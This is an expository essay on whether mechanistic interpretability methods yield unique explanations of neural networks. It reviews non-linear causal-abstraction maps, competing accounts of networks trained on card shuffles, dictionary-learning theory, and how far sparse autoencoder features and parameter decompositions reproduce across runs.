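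Under this requirement, some competing explanations might become parts of a single account. For example, one explanation places OR in the first neuron and another places it in the third. Each is right that overwriting its neuron changes the answer to OR, but each leaves out the other neuron, so a complete account would have to include both. The ablation test that Bushnaq and colleagues use should also remove some candidates, since a circuit that works alone may fail when some of the deleted neurons are restored. But Méloux and colleagues didn't count how many explanations would survive these stricter tests, so their experiment shows that the usual standards don't give a unique answer and leaves open whether better ones would.

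### Maps that fit any algorithm

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers rarely look for it in a single neuron. They train a *map* that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between inputs, and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear and does little more than rotate the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

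Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like, provided it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
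- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

Fitting perfectly means passing every test that swaps values between real inputs. The second condition makes this possible because each input produces distinct activations. An unrestricted map can, in effect, identify the input from its activations and look up the values that the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can choose activations that happen to lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network provides little more than a way to identify the input. This resembles the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues invented, except that the memorised answers are now in the map instead of the components. Sutter and colleagues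 describe the proof as relying on "a form of extreme overfitting".

Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, since a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete stories such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first, then picks the other person.

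Of the four models, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet the maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to all four before training, when their weights were random and none could do the task. The maps also fitted the small models after training, though less well. In the largest model, the most complex map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that can do the task.

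In a simpler experiment, the choice of map changed what a researcher would conclude about where a small network stores an algorithm's intermediate variables. The network took two pairs of items and output "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the variables were much harder to locate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as previous researchers had found. With more powerful maps, they were about equally easy to locate in every layer.

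The natural reply is to allow only linear maps, which makes a good fit somewhat informative again. In the mango task, linear maps fitted the largest model badly before training and well only once it had learned the task.

But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some things non-linearly. A method that relies on this assumption can't test it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the results from these maps follow the model's own performance more closely, but they admit they "cannot make this intuition formal". Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they too may have been supplying some of the algorithm.

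Requiring the map to work on new data is a less arbitrary restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on stories with one set of names and tested it on stories with different names, it did badly, as we would expect if it had memorised answers. But their maps did well on new stories with familiar names, so an ordinary test on held-out data wouldn't have exposed the problem.

We could also count the map as part of the explanation, in the spirit of *Really Real Patterns*, which requires a short program to connect a pattern to the physical system. An explanation that uses an eight-layer network to connect a one-variable algorithm to a language model would then count as complex. This would rule out the worst cases, but we would still have to decide how much complexity in the map to accept for a given gain in accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Researchers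 had the same argument about probes, the classifiers they train to read information from activations, and never settled it.

Researchers can use untrained networks to check an explanation without already knowing the correct one. If a kind of map can make a random network appear to implement an algorithm, then the same success on a trained network is very weak evidence that the trained network implements it. This check can help identify empty explanations, but it gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another when both pass.

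### Comparing networks without explaining them

Perhaps we can know that two networks work in the same way without knowing which explanation of either is correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls this *interpretive equivalence*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva compare two networks by first making variants of each, changing parts that don't matter to the task. A variant should work in the same way as its original. They then check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, and do the same for the second network. If the networks are always closer to their own variants, the pair scores 0. If they are closer only half the time, we can't tell the other network from a variant,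 and the pair scores 1.

They tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, which fits the real-patterns view better than a yes-or-no result would.

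Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on a task like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had concluded that models within each family use the same circuit and that the two families use different ones. The scores fit this conclusion, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a couple of pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

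This doesn't fully avoid the problem of uniqueness. To make variants of a network, Sun and Toneva have to know which parts don't matter, so they need a circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many circuits. Sun and Toneva also measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, which relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned. Even a perfect score would show only that two networks share whatever explanations they have.

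### Five cards and two explanations

The rival XOR explanations came from an exhaustive search. In another case, two teams analyzed the same kind of network by hand and arrived at conflicting explanations.

The networks had learned to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one after another always gives the same result as a single one of the 120. Each shuffle can also be undone by one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a *group*, and this one is S₅. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

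In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks turn shuffles into matrices. A five-by-five table can show where each card goes in a shuffle of five cards. Multiplying two of these tables gives the table for doing one shuffle after the other. Mathematicians call a set of matrices that mirrors a group in this way a *representation*.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and then compares the product with each of the 120 possible answers. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. With five-by-five matrices, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started. The sum is 5 if the candidate is right, because undoing it puts all five cards back, and at most 3 if it is wrong. The network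 they studied most closely used a more compact four-by-four version of the matrices, along with a number, 1 or −1, that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of two-card swaps.

They had good evidence for this. Scores calculated from these two representations accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network did no worse when they removed the rest. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activations that matched the product of the four-by-four matrices, the network did worse than random guessing.

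Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons respond to only a few sets of shuffles, such as all the shuffles that move the fifth card to first place. Each of these sets is a *coset*, formed by combining every shuffle in a smaller group inside S₅ (here, the shuffles that leave one particular card in place) with one fixed shuffle.

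In their example, a neuron helps check whether the fifth card ends up first. It adds two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle puts the fifth card, and the other depends on which position the second shuffle moves to first place.

| Place | Number from the first shuffle | Number from the second shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

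If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to the front, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel, and the fifth card is now first. If the places differ, the numbers don't cancel. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, which is also the result when the numbers cancel, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. Together, neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place can identify any shuffle by ruling out the places where each card isn't, so this account doesn't require the network to multiply matrices.

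Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments, so both teams had evidence from interventions. After comparing the two explanations at length, Stander and colleagues wrote that even in this case it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident in the results.

### A third explanation and a way to rank them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a geometric structure that both teams had missed. If each corner of a tetrahedron stands for one of four cards, every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The weights of a network trained on four cards contain such a tetrahedron. For five cards, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

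On this account, each neuron belongs to a pair of points, which may be the same point twice, so a complete set needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Each neuron measures how far apart the shuffles put its two points along a certain direction. If all the neurons use the same direction and every pair has a neuron, the score for a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer. An ideal network of this kind that gets one question right must therefore get all 14,400 right.

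The new account partly reconciles the old ones. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights fit their pattern if and only if the weights have both the matrix property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the coset property that Stander and colleagues noticed. Both earlier teams had described the neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer.

The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-by-four representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons.

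To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues didn't rely on interventions alone. They repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't explain, and the results still pointed in its favour. Instead, they asked how much each explanation helps someone *prove* about a network. The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to try all 14,400 questions. This takes no understanding, but it is slow. With a good explanation, there should be a shortcut:

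1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Work out by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the next best one.
3. Work out the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised network's.
4. Count the questions on which the preference is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

The program that does this has to be safe against bad explanations. If the explanation is false, the program may guarantee less than the network's true accuracy, but never more. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and got these averages:

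| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Points and pairs | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The new account's guarantees averaged 50.4 per cent, but they varied sharply between networks. The guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, and about half had no guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that 45 networks didn't fit their account, because the direction varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of points were missing. The 55 that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. This is enough to account for the whole overall average, so the networks that didn't fit had guarantees of zero or very close to it.

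Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the matrix account. They say they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The matrix account leaves out how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, which is the step a proof would need most.

### Whether the ranking measures truth

Constructivists can welcome this test because it ranks explanations by what people can do with them. Trying every question gives the best guarantee but takes the longest, so whether the shortcut is better depends on how much we value time compared with certainty. For a network this small, the shortcut saves only a second and a half, which is too little to matter.

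But we can't choose the result as we might choose to prefer short explanations. An attractive description of the wrong mechanism will usually give an idealised network so far from the real one that the difference leaves no useful guarantee. A lookup table wouldn't help either, because checking 14,400 memorised answers takes as long as trying every question. A strong guarantee that takes little computation is good evidence that the explanation has captured something that makes the network work.

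A weak guarantee is much harder to interpret. The coset account got 0 per cent, yet the pattern it describes was present in all 100 networks. So knowing about cosets isn't enough to prove that the network is accurate, at least with the program that Wu and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge that the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions where the explanation was vague, and that a poor guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation. The new account also got 0 per cent for 45 networks, but in those cases the reason was that it was false of them.

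So the test measures only whether an explanation is accurate and complete enough to derive one fact about the outputs with little computation, which is a narrower standard than truth. Two different explanations could pass equally well, and the test gives no reason to think that only one ever will. Also requiring proofs about the network's behaviour under ablation would be more informative, since the guarantee here covers only ordinary questions.

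The group networks are still better evidence for a ground truth than XOR is. Two explanations that looked incompatible turned out to be parts of a third, which also explained things that neither of them could. Some of the XOR explanations might also turn out to be parts of a larger one if researchers allowed a richer vocabulary than logic gates and required every neuron to be accounted for. On the real-patterns view, we should expect such a third pattern when two real patterns overlap, and it is better because it predicts more.

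But the reconciliation covers only 55 of the 100 networks. The networks whose direction varied from neuron to neuron tended to have larger weights and higher error, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training had stopped at a poor solution. Both older descriptions apply to the neurons in all 45 remaining networks, but Wu and colleagues can't yet fully explain how those networks combine two shuffles.

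## Whether different methods find the same parts in language models

Nobody designed the computations inside a language model, and nobody can search through all its possible explanations, as Méloux and colleagues did for networks of about a dozen neurons. But researchers can run a method twice from different random starting points, or run two methods on the same model, and check whether the results contain the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write that if they do, this suggests the parts are the right ones. That inference works only if the same wrong answer is unlikely to turn up twice. For one family of methods, mathematicians have worked out conditions that rule this out.

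### When only one dictionary fits

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a form of *sparse dictionary learning*. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each data point really is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary:

y = Aa

Here y is a data point, the m columns of the matrix A are the true directions, and the vector a gives the amount of each direction in y. At most k entries of a are nonzero. We see the data points but not A or the vectors a.

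Suppose someone finds another matrix B, also with m columns, that reproduces every data point exactly while using at most k columns at a time. Hillar and Sommer ask when B must have the same columns as A, apart from their order and scale. (No method could recover the scale, because doubling a column and halving its amounts leaves the data unchanged.)

The main condition is that two different lists, each with at most k nonzero entries, never give the same data point. This requires any 2k columns of A to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. There must also be enough data. If we draw k + 1 random data points for every combination of k columns, B matches A with probability one.

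The pentagon network meets the condition if only one feature is ever on. In that case k is 1, and the condition requires only that no two columns lie along the same line, which is true of a pentagon's five directions. The data then lie on five lines through the origin, and a dictionary of five directions can reproduce each point using a single direction only if it has a direction along each line. But if two features can be on at once, the condition requires any four columns to be independent, which is impossible in a plane. Any two directions that aren't parallel can then reproduce every point, if we allow negative amounts as the theorem does, so the data no longer determine the pentagon's directions.

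If the conditions hold and two SAEs both reproduce the data, they must agree. So if they disagree, either the training failed or the activations break one of the conditions, and there are several they could break:

- The theorem requires exact reconstruction, whereas real SAEs always leave some error. Hillar and Sommer expect a version for noisy data to hold, but they didn't prove one.
- B must have the same number of columns as A. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether the number is definite.
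- Every combination of k features must occur, but most topics rarely occur together. By our calculation, an SAE with 16,384 units and 64 active at a time would need more than 10<sup>182</sup> data points to meet the theorem's requirement. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments usually succeed with less data than their theorems require.
- Features may crowd into a small space, like days of the week around a circle. Seven directions in one plane break the independence condition as soon as two of them can be active together.

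The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the dictionary, even if only one fits. And it assumes that a true list of directions generated the data, which constructivists doubt is the case for language models.

### The same data from a different starting point

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a layer of neurons in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 units and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

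An SAE's units come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs up the units of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each unit reads from one direction and writes to another, so they ran the algorithm once for each direction. They counted a pair as shared only if both runs produced it and the two units had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both directions. By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their units. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's units still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

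The overlap shrank when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more units or let more of them be active at once, and it grew with longer training. Many of the unmatched units had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. So a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss some features another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

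Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which features fail to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, but few units were close to this average. About half were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With ten times as much training data, about 8 per cent were still unstable.

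The type of SAE made a large difference. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of its most active units and switches off the others. A ReLU SAE can have any number of active units, but training penalises their total activity. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each unit.

| Type | Active units | Variation explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
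| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE gave the most consistent results between runs but explained the activations worst. Consistency between runs therefore can't be the only test of a method. A method that returned the network's neurons would give the same answer every time, but this wouldn't be evidence that neurons are the correct parts.

The unstable units also mattered less to the SAE's reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing them still did much less damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable units also tended to mention superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable units.

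As a group, however, the unstable directions occupied roughly the same region of the activation space in each run, so they weren't random. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable directions occupied. It is as if two people agreed that a model stores the days of the week in a certain plane but drew different axes on it.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features directions of their own, put the other 20 in a single plane, and summed eight features to make each data point. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They reliably found the plane too, but individual directions within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the theorem, since any three directions in a plane break its independence condition.

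In this case, the runs disagreed about features that existed. The data contained enough information for Gerasimov and colleagues to partly recover the 20 features. They took data points with one active unstable unit and grouped them by what remained unexplained. The disagreement came from a limitation of SAEs, so it did not prove that there was nothing to find.

We can't assume the same is true of GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiment shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Nobody put 20 features into a plane in GPT-2, and only the plane may really be there. If so, someone who believes in ground truth could say that the plane is the correct part and that SAEs go wrong by dividing it. On the real-patterns view, several sets of axes might describe the plane equally well.

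### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the random seed is a mild test, because everything else about the method stays the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, changed the number of units instead. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, on one layer of GPT-2.

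To test completeness, Leask and colleagues used *SAE stitching*, which moves units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a unit reduces the smaller SAE's error, the unit captures something the smaller SAE had missed, and they call it *novel*. If adding it increases the error, the stitched SAE probably includes the same information twice. In that case, they replace the similar units in the smaller SAE with the new one.

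Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted units by cosine similarity. Units whose similarity to every unit in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually reduced the error when added, so they treated all such units as novel. (For SAEs trained on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4.) By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 units in their second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the novel units to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

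So the smaller SAE was incomplete, not just less detailed. There is no sign that the larger ones were complete either, since doubling the units from 49,152 to 98,304 still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

Training larger SAEs may not eventually give us the full list of features, because they do more than add missing ones. Some units in the larger SAEs resembled several units in a smaller one, as though they combined them. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions that another SAE has learned. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large SAE.

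The large SAE had a unit for Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE divided it into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such divisions made sense, Leask and colleagues showed a language model the descriptions of the smaller parts and asked which of five units they came from. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-SAE's units also closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 units. Larger SAEs therefore seem to have many units that combine what smaller SAEs represent separately.

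This shows that many SAE units have meaningful parts, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the units whole. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and a circuit that looks up his date of birth would have to use that information. As with the model that represents both elephants and their attributes, some circuits might respond to Einstein and others to scientists in general.

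Leask and colleagues' results also show that agreement between seeds is weak evidence that SAEs have found GPT-2's true features. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the units had a close match. But 43 per cent of the units in the second-smallest SAE had no close match in the smallest, so the high agreement must depend heavily on the SAEs being the same size.

Another shared setting, the random seed, may have misled other researchers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's success probably depended on the shared seed.

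### A dictionary made from labels

Comparing SAEs with one another can't reveal a mistake that they all make. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead compared SAEs with a dictionary they had made themselves. They tested GPT-2 Small on a task like the one about the mango. They knew the relevant facts about each sentence, such as which names it contained and in what order, so they could calculate a direction for each fact. They treated these directions, which they called a *supervised dictionary*, as a stand-in for the ground truth.

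Researchers could control GPT-2's answers very well by editing its activations along these directions. SAEs also found features clearly connected to the task, but these controlled the answers less effectively. The SAEs sometimes failed to represent a fact that mattered because a slightly stronger one overshadowed it. They also split some yes-or-no facts into many narrower features that were harder to interpret.

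This is better evidence of a fault in SAEs than disagreement between seeds is, because the supervised dictionary shows that a more effective description existed. However, people can label only the facts they think of. The supervised dictionary controls GPT-2's answers, so it must capture something the model uses, but another set of labels might have worked just as well.

### Dividing parameters instead

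Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that dividing parameters would avoid feature splitting, because needlessly narrow components should fail their ablation test. Suppose a mechanism needs two components, but a decomposition divides it into fifty, one for each of fifty inputs. On each input, the test will sometimes leave many of the other 49 components switched on. Their effects add up, so the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction.

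The experiments supported this. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method four times on the 67-million-parameter model, with eight times as many components available in the largest run as in the smallest, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their units whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

They also checked how often a component or unit had more than one match in a larger version, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. This happened for 57 per cent of the units in a small transcoder but only 2.7 per cent of the components in their smallest decomposition. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because their components often match poorly between runs, and a component with no match can't have more than one.

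To measure this, they compared two decompositions that started from different seeds. For each component in one, they found the component in the other with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The components in the first three rows of the table are rank-one matrices, each with one input direction and one output direction.

| What is compared | Average best match | Before training |
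|---|---|---|
| Input directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Output directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Rank-one components combined into groups | 0.32 | not given |
| Transcoder units, trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 | not given |
| Transcoder units, trained to match each layer | 0.81 | not given |

The figure for whole components is low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their input and output directions. Even so, the two decompositions clearly have much less in common than their similar sizes would suggest, so the method seems to determine how many components the model needs but not which ones.

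The runs may disagree because individual rank-one components don't matter. Two runs could divide the same mechanism differently and still agree on the whole, as with the extra matrix in the pentagon network. If this were the main reason for the disagreement, combining the components into groups should make the runs agree much better, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method could be to blame for the small increase, since Bushnaq and colleagues rarely relied on it in their analysis.

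The ordinary transcoder is the most consistent method in the table, but it splits features and may reproduce a layer's outputs by the wrong mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think that consistency is desirable but that mechanistic faithfulness probably matters more. They also doubt that consistency is achievable, even though they describe their components as candidates for the ground truth. Networks may be good at learning because many different settings of their parameters work well, and there may similarly be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful. But they haven't shown that such a space exists, and their own decomposition failed the most demanding ablation tests, so a better method might be more consistent.

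### Decomposing only what a task needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, got much better agreement by looking only for the components that a model needs for chosen inputs. Their method puts everything else into one large leftover component for each weight matrix. The leftover stays switched on for ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs the method tries to disrupt the model's answers by removing all or part of it. The small components therefore have to produce those answers by themselves.

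Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this method to the same 67-million-parameter model, with only two chosen inputs, the lines of Python code "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers almost always complete these with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the input directions.

They also decomposed the model for each line separately. Of the 77 components they had found for the two lines together, 18 had a strong match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both. The remaining eight had no strong match. The separate decompositions wouldn't have matched the joint one this well if the method had produced arbitrary components each time.

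The targeted method doesn't recover the same components as the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the targeted components handle only the part of the activation space that the chosen inputs reach, so they are "not directly identical" to the full ones. The two methods did agree on a toy model, the compressed computation network, where targeting three of the hundred functions produced three components that matched those from the full decomposition. But the network's designers turned out to be wrong about what it was computing, so this agreement shows only that two versions of a method can find the same parts.

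A test on a larger model provides better evidence that the targeted components capture real causes. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of components, each with one component specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped their output directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. They hadn't trained the components to allow such swaps. The result supports the view that a network has one correct explanation, but a different division of the same weights might allow the same swap.

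### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Two runs might also agree because of the network's architecture or input text rather than anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists studies in which probes, SAEs and even causal methods produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes that researchers randomise the network's weights, apply the same method again, and accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. In the paper's test with probes, this control eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

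Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar control for their SAEs. They repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cutoffs for counting two directions as similar. An automatic test of whether the features had understandable descriptions wouldn't have reliably distinguished the two networks' features, because those from the random network could still score highly. The drop in stability shows that the stable features in the trained GPT-2 reflect something it learned, and a constructivist has no good reason to deny this.

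The figures for parameter decomposition before training are a different kind of control because they come from untrained decompositions. They show that training the decompositions brings two runs closer together. To find out whether the runs agree because of what the network has learned, researchers would have to decompose a network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a random-network test "a very low bar". It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and reporting how uncertain it is. The share of runs in which a feature reappears is a natural measure of that uncertainty, but researchers need to vary more than the seed. If they varied only the seed, the features in Leask and colleagues' SAEs would look about 94 per cent reproducible, even though many of them disappear when the dictionary is half the size.
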